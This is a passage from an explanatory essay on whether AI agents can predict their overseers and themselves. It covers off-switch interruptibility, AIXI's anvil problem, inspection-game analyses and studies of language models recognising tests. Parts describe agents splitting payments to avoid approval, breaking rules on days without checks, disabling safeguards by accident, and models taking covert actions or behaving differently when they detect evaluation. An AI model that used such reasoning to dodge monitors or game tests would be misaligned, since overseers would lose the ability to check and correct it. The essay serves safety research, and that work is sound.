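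Orseau and Armstrong also prove that a much more general agent can be safely interruptible. This agent goes through a list of all the deterministic worlds that a program can compute, acts as if it were in the first one that fits its experience, and explores at random for longer and longer periods. They could not use AIXI for this proof because AIXI does not explore enough to guarantee that it will eventually act well.

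### The anvil problem

AIXI has a different limitation, which is that none of its hypotheses describes the destruction of its own computation. Its formula assumes that it will keep receiving percepts and choosing actions. Suppose a robot that runs AIXI considers dropping an anvil on its own computer. It can predict what its camera will show as the anvil falls, but it expects another observation after that, and it may drop the anvil to find out what that observation is. Critics of AIXI call this the anvil problem.

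Expanding AIXI's hypotheses to include programs that stop does not obviously help. A program that stops when the anvil lands needs extra code, so AIXI gives it less weight than a program without that code. The two make the same predictions until the anvil lands, so no earlier observation can make up the difference.

AIXI can still represent its death indirectly. Some of the programs it considers run forever without producing another percept, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

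$$L(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

In this formula, ν(*e* | *h*, *a*) is the probability of percept *e* after history *h* and action *a*. Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and where every reward is 0. An agent that knows its true environment therefore tries to avoid death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but seeks it if they lie between −1 and 0.

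AIXI's estimate of this danger is unreliable, because it treats every step it survives as evidence that it is safe. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in a harmless world or in one that has a 10% chance of destroying it at each step. If it survives 20 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of about 11%, and after 100 steps, about 1 in 38,000. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of dying on the path it follows goes to zero, whatever the real chance is. The estimate can stay high for actions AIXI doesn't take, so it might keep believing that dropping the anvil is deadly as long as it never does so. Any learner whose only evidence was its own survival would have the same problem, however well it could predict itself.

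Researchers who work on AIXI have replied that it can learn about such dangers from observation. They argue that, for AIXI, the end of all observations is no different from a screen that stays black while the reward stays low, and AIXI does consider programs that produce this. It can also learn how its body works by watching its own arm through its camera. Its trainers can give it a low reward whenever it approaches something dangerous, as parents scold small children. They add that any agent, human or not, may not know that an anvil is dangerous until it has evidence.

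Critics answer that AIXI may learn the wrong lesson from its trainers. If it loses reward at a cliff edge only when a trainer is near the controls, it may conclude that the cliff is safe once she leaves. It may also jump to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom.

The researchers are right about damage that leaves the agent running. If someone switches the robot off every evening and on again every morning, AIXI can later observe any loss of reward and learn what causes it. Their reply is less convincing for a first, permanent shutdown, because AIXI would have to generalise from other events and might do so wrongly.

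AIXI can also learn about the kind of filter that Q-learning ignores. Its history records the actions it chose, so if a device in the robot swaps two of them, AIXI treats the swap as part of its environment. It could learn that large payments fail and find a way around the filter. AIXI can't account for the destruction of its own computation because its definition separates the agent from the world, and predicting its own choices perfectly would not change that.

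### Predicting actions and percepts together

Joint AIXI does away with more of this boundary than Self-AIXI does. But as Wyeth and Hutter show, its predictor, ξ^U, can fail in an environment that copies each action into the next percept. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that ξ^U gives to the correct percepts, taken together, goes to zero:

$$\xi^{U}(a_1 \dots a_t \,\|\, a_1 \dots a_t) \to 0$$

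The double bar separates the percepts from the actions that led to them, and here the percepts and actions are identical. For ordinary AIXI, this probability stays above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are, because its hypotheses include the copying environment.

No program can generate the action sequences that cause the failure. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions because AIXI's own choices come from a process that none of its hypotheses can reproduce. This limit on self-modelling is not enough to cause the failure, because once the predictor's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it learns the copying environment even though it still can't foresee all the adversary's actions.

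The difference arises because, in the copying environment, the original predictor repeatedly leaves some probability for there being no next percept. Martin and colleagues would interpret this missing probability as a chance of dying. Rescaling removes this mistake, but it also removes the agent's only way of representing its death as an end to its percepts.

Neither of Wyeth and Hutter's results concerns damage to the agent's own computer, so they don't settle whether joint AIXI would drop the anvil.

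### Leaving a safeguard out on purpose

Designers might try to make an agent ignore its off-switch by keeping the switch out of its world-model. Yudkowsky calls this kind of design epistemic exclusion. The AI does not model some chosen part of reality, or models it only in a restricted way, and does not want to model it better. If it did want to, and could change itself, it might remove the restriction. The design could also be used to stop an AI from modelling human minds in detail, which would make it less able to manipulate its programmers.

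The difficulty in his basement example is that the AI may build a substitute for the model it is not supposed to have. If a freezer in the basement raises the electricity bill and a leak there makes the kitchen smell, such a substitute would help an AI that has to predict the bill and the smell.

Yudkowsky gives a similar example from arithmetic, in which a mathematician must never know whether 333 is prime. But the digits of 333 add up to 9, so it is divisible by 9, and multiplying 3 by 111 also reveals a factor. An AI would have to avoid a lot of ordinary arithmetic to remain ignorant.

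An approval rule would be just as hard to hide. Suppose the designers of the invoice program remove every mention of the clerk from its training data but still train it to predict when payments arrive. The program can learn that payments above £10,000 take a day longer and represent this as a fact about large payments, which is all it needs to know to split them.

Q-learning avoids this problem because its update rule doesn't take into account what happens to blocked attempts. It therefore ignores the evidence about the filter, whereas an AI with an excluded topic still has to find some explanation for that evidence.

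Yudkowsky accepts that a partial exclusion may be good enough in practice, for example to keep an AI from modelling people in too much detail. An off-switch is a harder case, because a single fact about it can be enough for the AI to form a plan.

### Knowing about a safeguard without opposing it

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* recommends designing an AI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If the AI has an off-switch, its designers should first work out how to make it want the switch to exist, and then how to guard the switch. They should still build physical barriers as a backup, like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor.

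For a shutdown button, this means the AI must want to stop when someone presses it, and must want the operators to decide freely whether to press it. Simple attempts to add these wishes tend to replace one conflict with another. An AI that wants to have a button may still want nobody to press it, and an AI that wants to stop when someone presses the button may first build another machine to finish its work.

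Arbital allows exclusion as another way to satisfy the principle. The AI would make no plans about the button, and its other models and plans would not take the button into account. But the best explanation of the AI's surroundings includes the button, so a general search for good explanations would tend to find it. Arbital leaves open how designers could prevent this.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a system designed to have knowledge without goals. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. It can model agents, their plans and even the effects of its own answers, but training rewards it only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after it answers. Such a system could model exactly how an off-switch works without having a goal that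 depends on whether someone uses it.

The design also separates facts from claims. If someone writes on a web page that machines should resist being switched off, the data records the fact that they wrote this, and the Predictor has to explain why they did. This is meant to stop the Predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose writing it learns from. Bengio and colleagues set out what this sorting must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm for it.

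A guardrail then checks each answer before the system releases it. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer, *p*₁, and if it withholds the answer, *p*₀. The system withholds the answer if

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. For example, if α allows the odds of harm to rise by no more than half, the system withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, because this doubles the odds.

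Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous despite the guardrail. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards it for doing so. For example, if a disaster required 40 independent underestimates, each with a 50% chance of occurring, the chance of all 40 occurring would be about one in a trillion.

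But real errors may not be independent, since one misleading pattern in the data could cause many underestimates at once. The proof does not cover this case because it measures danger by what the data support rather than by what is true. The proof also covers only goals that arise within the Predictor. Somebody could still build an agent that uses the Predictor to plan, and that agent could query it for payments that would avoid the clerk. The Predictor would be able to answer, so preventing this would depend on the guardrail withholding the answer.

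### What ignorance costs

An agent that ignores its off-switch does not resist it, but has no reason to protect it either. The agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in whether the switch still works afterwards, so it will choose the plan that breaks the switch if that plan is slightly quicker. In the Off-Switch gridworld, Q-learning leaves the button alone because pressing it would require a detour. If the button were on the shortest route to the goal, the agent would press it on the way and disable the switch by accident. Similarly, an invoice program that was clearing disk space might delete the approval software because nothing in the program's model depended on that software.

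Such an agent may also fail to protect itself. Langlois and Everitt point out that the algorithms that ignore interventions won't learn to avoid damage that changes their actions, such as the effect of the whisky.

Orseau and Armstrong raise a related problem with planned interruptions. If someone shuts a robot down for an hour at 2 a.m. every day, the robot should put down whatever it is carrying beforehand, but an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to. They suggest that planned interruptions may need a completely different solution.

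The GreaterWrong wiki entry *Interruptibility* describes interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building an AI that lets its makers correct their mistakes. An agent can be safely interruptible and still do nothing to help its makers correct them. For example, it would not report a broken off-switch, because it would have no reason to check whether the switch worked.

A blind agent also makes its overseers depend entirely on the safeguard. A Q-learning agent keeps trying to do what its overseers block, like the agent in the three-route example whose model left out the monitor. If the filter fails for one night, the next attempt goes through.

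## When agent and overseer try to predict each other

The limits on self-prediction are more likely to protect a safeguard that makes its own predictions than one that doesn't, such as a timer or a fixed filter. Suppose a company replaces the clerk's £10,000 rule with an auditing program as complex as the invoice program. The auditor forecasts what the invoice program will do, perhaps by running a copy of it, and holds any payment it predicts will break the rules. The invoice program forecasts which payments the auditor will hold. Each program's forecast can now change what the other does, and each may gain by doing something the other did not forecast. Both conditions of the diagonal proof can therefore hold.

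### Inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved two theorems about predictors that are part of the world they predict. The theorems hold under any laws of physics and however much computing power the predictors have.

Let *U* be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on *U*:

- The setup function *X* gives the state in which the device starts, including the question it has to answer.
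- The conclusion function *Y* gives the device's answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no.

For example, someone might ask a computer at 9:00 whether the sky will be cloudy at noon. *X*(*u*) is then the computer's program, its data and this question, and *Y*(*u*) is the answer it displays at 11:00.

Now let Γ(*u*) be some fact about the universe, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup *x* such that in every history *u* with *X*(*u*) = *x*,

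$$Y(u) = 1 \;\Leftrightarrow\; \Gamma(u) = \gamma$$

This standard is demanding, because a device that is right 999 times in 1,000 does not count as inferring anything. But it is also very lenient, because a device gets credit even if it is right by accident, as Wolpert (2017) points out in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*.

The first theorem is that no device can infer its own conclusion. As in the diagonal proof, either answer to the question "Is your answer no?" would be wrong. Programming the device with the correct answer to such a question beforehand would not help.

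This theorem does not rule out an agent inferring facts about a monitor or an off-switch. Wolpert also proves that for any fact there is a possible device that infers it. He adds that his limits often do not matter in practice, because people usually want a device to infer only certain things.

### Why two devices cannot infer each other

Wolpert's second theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, so the question put to one never restricts the question put to the other.

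He illustrates this with a grid. Every square contains a purple particle and a yellow particle, each pointing up or down. The purple device's setup determines the row, and the yellow device's setup determines the column. Each device reports the direction of the particle of its own colour in the resulting square.

1. To answer "Does the yellow particle point up?", the purple device needs a row in which the two particles point the same way in every square.
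2. To answer "Does the yellow particle point down?", it needs a row in which they point opposite ways in every square.
3. To infer the purple device, the yellow device needs a column of each kind.
4. But the column in which all the pairs match crosses the row in which all the pairs are opposite. The particles in that square would have to point both the same way and opposite ways, which is impossible.

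The same thing happens if someone asks the auditor "Will the invoice program answer yes?" and asks the invoice program "Will the auditor answer no?" At least one of them must be wrong. If the auditor says yes and is right, the invoice program also says yes, which is wrong because the auditor didn't say no. If the auditor says no and is right, the invoice program also says no, which is wrong because the auditor did say no.

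The theorem does not determine which one fails. The invoice program might infer the auditor perfectly while the auditor fails to infer the invoice program. The result therefore limits the overseer as much as the agent, and on its own it is no reason to expect the safeguard to have the advantage.

### When good odds are enough

An agent rarely needs certainty, so the theorem matters less if devices can be nearly always right. Wolpert scores a device on each question by its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong, using the best setup for that question. The device's accuracy is the average of these scores. A device that is always right has an accuracy of 1, and one that answers by tossing a coin has an accuracy of 0.

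He shows that two distinguishable devices can both have accuracies as close to 1 as we like. Some combinations of questions still force one of the devices to make an error, but if these combinations are rare, they hardly affect either device's accuracy. They could be rare for an auditor that almost always asks the same question.

The limit returns if the setups are statistically independent. When each device has two equally likely setups, the accuracies ε₁ and ε₂ satisfy

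$$\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_2 \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

For example, both devices can have an accuracy of one half if each always answers one question correctly and guesses the other, so that each is right three-quarters of the time. If one device is always right, the other can do no better than a coin toss. In the grid, a perfect purple device has one row where all the pairs match and one where they are all opposite, so each column contains one pair of each kind.

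Keeping the agent's accuracy down in this way therefore depends on the overseer varying its questions at random, independently of what the agent does.

### An overseer that runs a copy

An overseer that can run an agent's code has an advantage over the agent. Wolpert calls this kind of ability strong inference. One device strongly infers another if it can put the other into any setup and correctly answer either question about the other's resulting conclusion ("Is it yes?" or "Is it no?"). Wolpert proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other.

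The weaker device cannot infer the stronger one even in the ordinary sense. Whatever the agent's setup, the overseer might be answering either of two questions about it, whose correct answers are opposite. But this proof shows only that the agent may not know which question the overseer is answering. It no longer applies if the invoice program knows that the auditor always asks whether a payment breaks the rules.

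Game theorists have studied overseers of this kind more directly. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can pay to simulate another to learn what it will do in the real game. Simulation is possible when the other player is an AI whose source code is available, and it may help the players cooperate when cooperation requires trust. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) adds that the simulating player may or may not be able to predict the other's source of randomness. If it can't, a simulation can reveal how likely each action is but not which one the other player will take.

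Suppose the auditor runs an exact copy of the invoice program on the same inputs and holds a payment whenever the copy breaks the rules. The invoice program may be unable to predict whether the auditor will hold its next payment, because that depends on its own choice. But it can know that the auditor will hold only payments that break the rules. This gives it a reason to follow the rules, so the safeguard works better if the program knows about it.

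### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

An overseer without the agent's code has to predict the agent from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much that behaviour reveals about what the agent will do after its environment changes. The paper assumes that the agent has a causal model of the world, hidden from the overseer, and takes the action that is best according to that model. It also assumes that the model is right about what each action leads to in the original environment.

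In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. Treatment A works for all of these patients and B for half. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone to this level.

Nobody has observed how the other 60% of patients respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure, so A may not be the better choice, even though it seems to be. The data allow A to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and B for anywhere from 20% to 80%. Because these ranges overlap, Bellot and colleagues can construct two models that fit the data equally well but favor different treatments. In one, A works for 80% of patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The AI may have learned either model, so the overseer can't tell which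 treatment it will choose.

When an outcome is simply success or failure, the overseer can rule out an action *d*\* if some other action *d* satisfies

$$P_d(z, \text{success}) \;>\; P_{d^*}(z, \text{success}) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

Here *z* is the new condition, and the probabilities come from the original environment. The left side is the worst that *d* could do under the new condition, and the right side is the best that *d*\* could do. If 90% of the original patients already had the new level of blood pressure, A would work for at least 90% and B for at most 55%. The overseer could then be sure that the AI would not choose B.

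Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed, but nobody knows how, the overseer cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour she has seen. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions, but the range widens again if the agent's model is slightly wrong or if the agent pursues a goal that only resembles the one its designers measure.

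Installing a new safeguard can be a change of this kind. If the company has observed the invoice program only under the old approval rule, it may not be able to tell from its records how the program will behave under the new one. This limit comes from a lack of data, not from self-reference. An agent predicting a human overseer from her past decisions would face the same limit if she acts on a causal model that the agent cannot see.

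### The inspection game

An agent that cannot predict exactly what its overseer will do may still know enough to make a decision. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check and another player decides whether to break a rule. Suppose that a violation gains the agent 4 if nobody checks and costs it 6 if the overseer does, while following the rule gains nothing. If the overseer checks with probability *q*, a violation is worth on average

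$$4(1-q) - 6q = 4 - 10q$$

This is zero when *q* is 0.4. The agent gains by breaking the rule when *q* is lower and by following it when *q* is higher. To choose between them, the agent needs to know only whether the frequency of checks is above or below 0.4, not when the next check will come or what the overseer expects it to do.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the general formulas. In equilibrium, the overseer checks with probability *g*/*p*, where *g* is the gain from a violation and *p* is the punishment. Here that is 4/10, since being caught turns a gain of 4 into a loss of 6. The agent breaks the rule with probability *k*/*r*, where *k* is the cost of a check and *r* is the overseer's reward for catching a violation. If a check costs 1 and catching a violation is worth 20, the agent breaks the rule 5% of the time. A harsher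 punishment would make checks less frequent but leave this 5% unchanged. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the game has no other equilibrium, so some violations always remain.

An overseer can do better than this by announcing its strategy and committing to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses inspectors who do this. If the overseer commits to checking half the time, the agent loses 1 on average from each violation, so it follows the rule. This works only if the agent knows how often the overseer checks, or at least believes that it checks often enough.

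The dates of the checks do matter, though, as this table shows for the same payoffs:

| Chance of a check | Average gain from always breaking the rule | Average gain for an agent that knows every date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | −4 | 0.8 |

An agent that knows the date of every check can break the rule on the other days, so even frequent checks don't deter it completely. If the overseer hides the dates, checking on half the days is enough to deter violations every day. But hiding the dates achieves much less if checks are too rare. When the chance of a check is 0.2, an agent that knows none of the dates still gains 2 on average from each violation.

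The same effect appears in real inspections. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, study nursing homes in the United States, where inspections are usually unannounced but often come on a predictable schedule. The homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and patient survival falls and rises with it. Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, find that random inspections are best when a worker's main task is to prevent breakdowns, and predictable ones when it is to produce breakthroughs. Since safeguards exist mainly to prevent harm, this finding favours random checks.

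### What secrecy, randomness and complexity hide

An overseer can keep the frequency of checks secret, but an agent that sees many checks will learn it. Suppose the agent thinks the frequency is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, and can tell after each round whether there was a check. It will take about 55 rounds on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the right answer. Telling 0.39 from 0.41 would take about 5,500 rounds, but the agent loses only 0.1 per round by confusing these two. Secrecy lasts longer if the agent can detect a check only by breaking the rule, because it then has to risk being caught to learn the frequency. If the overseer shuts the agent down the first time she catches it, the agent may never learn the frequency.

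Randomness can hide the date of the next check indefinitely. If each check is independent of the others, even an agent that has watched a million rounds can't predict the next one any better. This works only if the agent can't predict the overseer's source of randomness and the overseer isn't limited to a fixed number of checks. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector has to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer period, and the other player can count them and so knows when none are left.

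An overseer that is much more complex than the agent could remain unpredictable however long the agent watches. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be very complex, even with unlimited data and computing power. But greater complexity doesn't guarantee that the overseer is unpredictable, because simple predictors can learn some sequences that are vastly more complex than they are. Complexity also doesn't necessarily hide how often checks happen. If the overseer chooses the dates by an extremely complicated calculation but checks only one day in five, the agent can learn this frequency and benefit from breaking the rule.

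An overseer that keeps reacting to the agent can make even the frequency hard to learn. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young explain why the rational players in their theorem, who are unsure of each other's payoffs, fail to predict each other. When one player acts on its prediction, the other may notice and change its behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong. The predicted probabilities can therefore be far from the true ones a positive fraction of the time, however long the players watch each other.

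This supports the argument about hidden safeguards better than Wolpert's theorems do, because it applies to probabilities as well as exact predictions, and more observation does not solve the problem. But the overseer's predictions of the agent can fail for the same reason. She can break the loop by committing to a fixed frequency above 0.4, which makes her easier to predict and deters the agent.

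Secrecy and randomness protect a safeguard because the agent lacks information, not because of self-reference. An outside observer with the same information would be just as ignorant, even though it doesn't have to model itself. A company that relies on secret dates could therefore lose its protection if someone leaked the schedule, even if the invoice program got no better at predicting itself. When two programs react to each other's predictions, however, an observer that neither of them reacts to may be able to predict both.

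## What language models can predict about themselves and their oversight

Researchers can test these ideas on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They can ask a model what it would do in some situation, then put it in that situation and compare its prediction with its behaviour. They can also check whether the model can tell a test from ordinary use. If an agent needs little self-knowledge to understand its oversight, some models should predict their own behaviour badly but recognise tests well.

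### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to continue a list of animals. The model had to reply at once, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the list in a separate conversation and checked whether its prediction was right.

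Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

An outsider might learn just as much from the same examples, so the researchers also trained models to predict each other:

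| Target | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

More examples did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. Where its answers changed, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

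Binder and colleagues suspect that a model works out the start of its answer internally and then reads off the letter. This would explain why the models failed on questions about long answers, such as what they would name the main character of a story. A model's advantage in predicting itself also disappeared when the researchers asked whether it would change its answer if the user said "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

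The diagonal proof does not explain these errors. Each model made its prediction in one conversation and acted in another, so the prediction could not affect what it did. Fine-tuning also removed many of the errors, which would have been impossible if they were mathematically unavoidable.

### Predicting habits

Overseers usually care more about how often a model lies or breaks a rule than about the second letter of its answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured such habits in 12 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. They also asked each model how often it would behave in these ways under various conditions. Their score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions carry no information.

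| What the models were shown | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself therefore predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. The average measured behaviour of the other models had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's own behaviour. Self-knowledge would still have been useful on some tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, because almost all the reliable variation on those tests was specific to the model.

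When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situation, the models consistently gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points. The most advanced models were not clearly better than smaller ones at describing themselves, although the data do not rule out a small improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the training. This resembles the self-reference in the theorems, because teaching a model about its behaviour changes the behaviour it has to learn about. But the behaviour doesn't have to differ from every prediction, so further rounds of training might make the two match.

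Ordinary training could explain the weak results. Models learn from a great deal of text about AI assistants, but Blandfort and Pawar point out that nothing in this training rewards a model for keeping track of its own habits. They also suggest that Binder and colleagues had more success because a model can compute the second letter of an answer while it processes the question, whereas it does not compute at any one moment how often it lies across hundreds of situations.

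### Reporting internal states

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several Claude models could report what was happening inside them. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) that a word such as "dust" produces, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

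With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The standard Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Lindsey also checked that the injected patterns did not make the model more likely to answer yes to other questions. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model reported detecting nothing and then wrote that the ocean was calm.

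Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such a model may be detecting only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but the researchers left its activations unchanged. Four openly available models often reported an injection in these trials as well, even after the researchers told them to distinguish the two cases. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept.

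Singh and colleagues found a simpler explanation for another apparent success. In an earlier study, models had to predict how strongly their stored knowledge competed with a false statement in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. In one version of the task, Llama 3 70B picked the right category out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the key terms in each statement, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. The model could therefore have succeeded without access to its internal state.

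*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test of whether models can report their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. A model wrote a sentence and judged whether its own temperature was high or low, and other models judged the writer's temperature from the same sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model was no more accurate than the others. When the researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was.

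Some results are more positive. In a 2025 experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different considerations when making decisions. The models could then report those weights accurately, although they may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing their own processing. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report simple internal signals, but leaves open whether models have special access to their own states without such training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on this question mixed.

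### Forecasting success

An agent that leaves the details of a plan to its later self needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

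The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A contract paid $1 if the model solved the task and cost it $1 if it failed, so it was worth accepting only if the chance of success was above one half. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

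The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. On longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports an even larger error from agents that had already finished their tasks. A Gemini model estimated a 77% chance that it had succeeded, but its actual success rate was 22%. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it on, and they kept more problems than they could solve.

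Barkan and colleagues argue that poor forecasts limit some of the risks from misaligned models for now, but that forecasts could improve quickly. Until then, an overconfident model that tried to get around its safeguards would often fail, giving overseers more chances to catch it.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use (deployment). In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked questions such as whether each one was an evaluation. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

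The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's other models. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents using tools.

A model can score well at recognising tests without knowing much about its overseers. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed depended on which model had written the replies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that a model may recognise a public test because it has memorised it. Either way, the model gets its answer from the text in front of it, so it doesn't need to understand its own workings.

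These scores also come from asking the model directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the model would notice without being asked, as long as it answers honestly. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often this reasoning mentions a possible test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate was below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few mentions.

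Other tests produce much higher rates. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, examined whether models covertly pursue goals that their developers did not intend. It reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run that aimed only to make a model more capable and included no safety training. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates come from different tests, so they don't show which model is more aware.

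Counting a model's written mentions of being tested works fairly well. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a language model that looked for such mentions agreed with human readers in 47 of 50 cases. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models, and the classifiers for all six scored above 0.7 at distinguishing test prompts from real ones. This shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the models use it.

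Developers report the same problem in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness significant and notes that the model does not always say when it is aware. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of conversations in the main set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity suggested that it was considering, without saying so, whether it might be in a test.

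### From recognising a test to acting on it

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether recognition affects behaviour by editing models' written reasoning. Adding or removing remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" changed how often the models took covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites a similar experiment by Anthropic, in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness made it more likely to misbehave in some of the scenarios designed to tempt it.

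Awareness of being tested can therefore affect behaviour, at least in some tests, and it makes safety training harder to judge. The training method in the joint study reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but mentions of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness may have distorted the results. For Claude Opus 4.8, however, Anthropic found that awareness of tests and reasoning about grading had only modest effects on behaviour.

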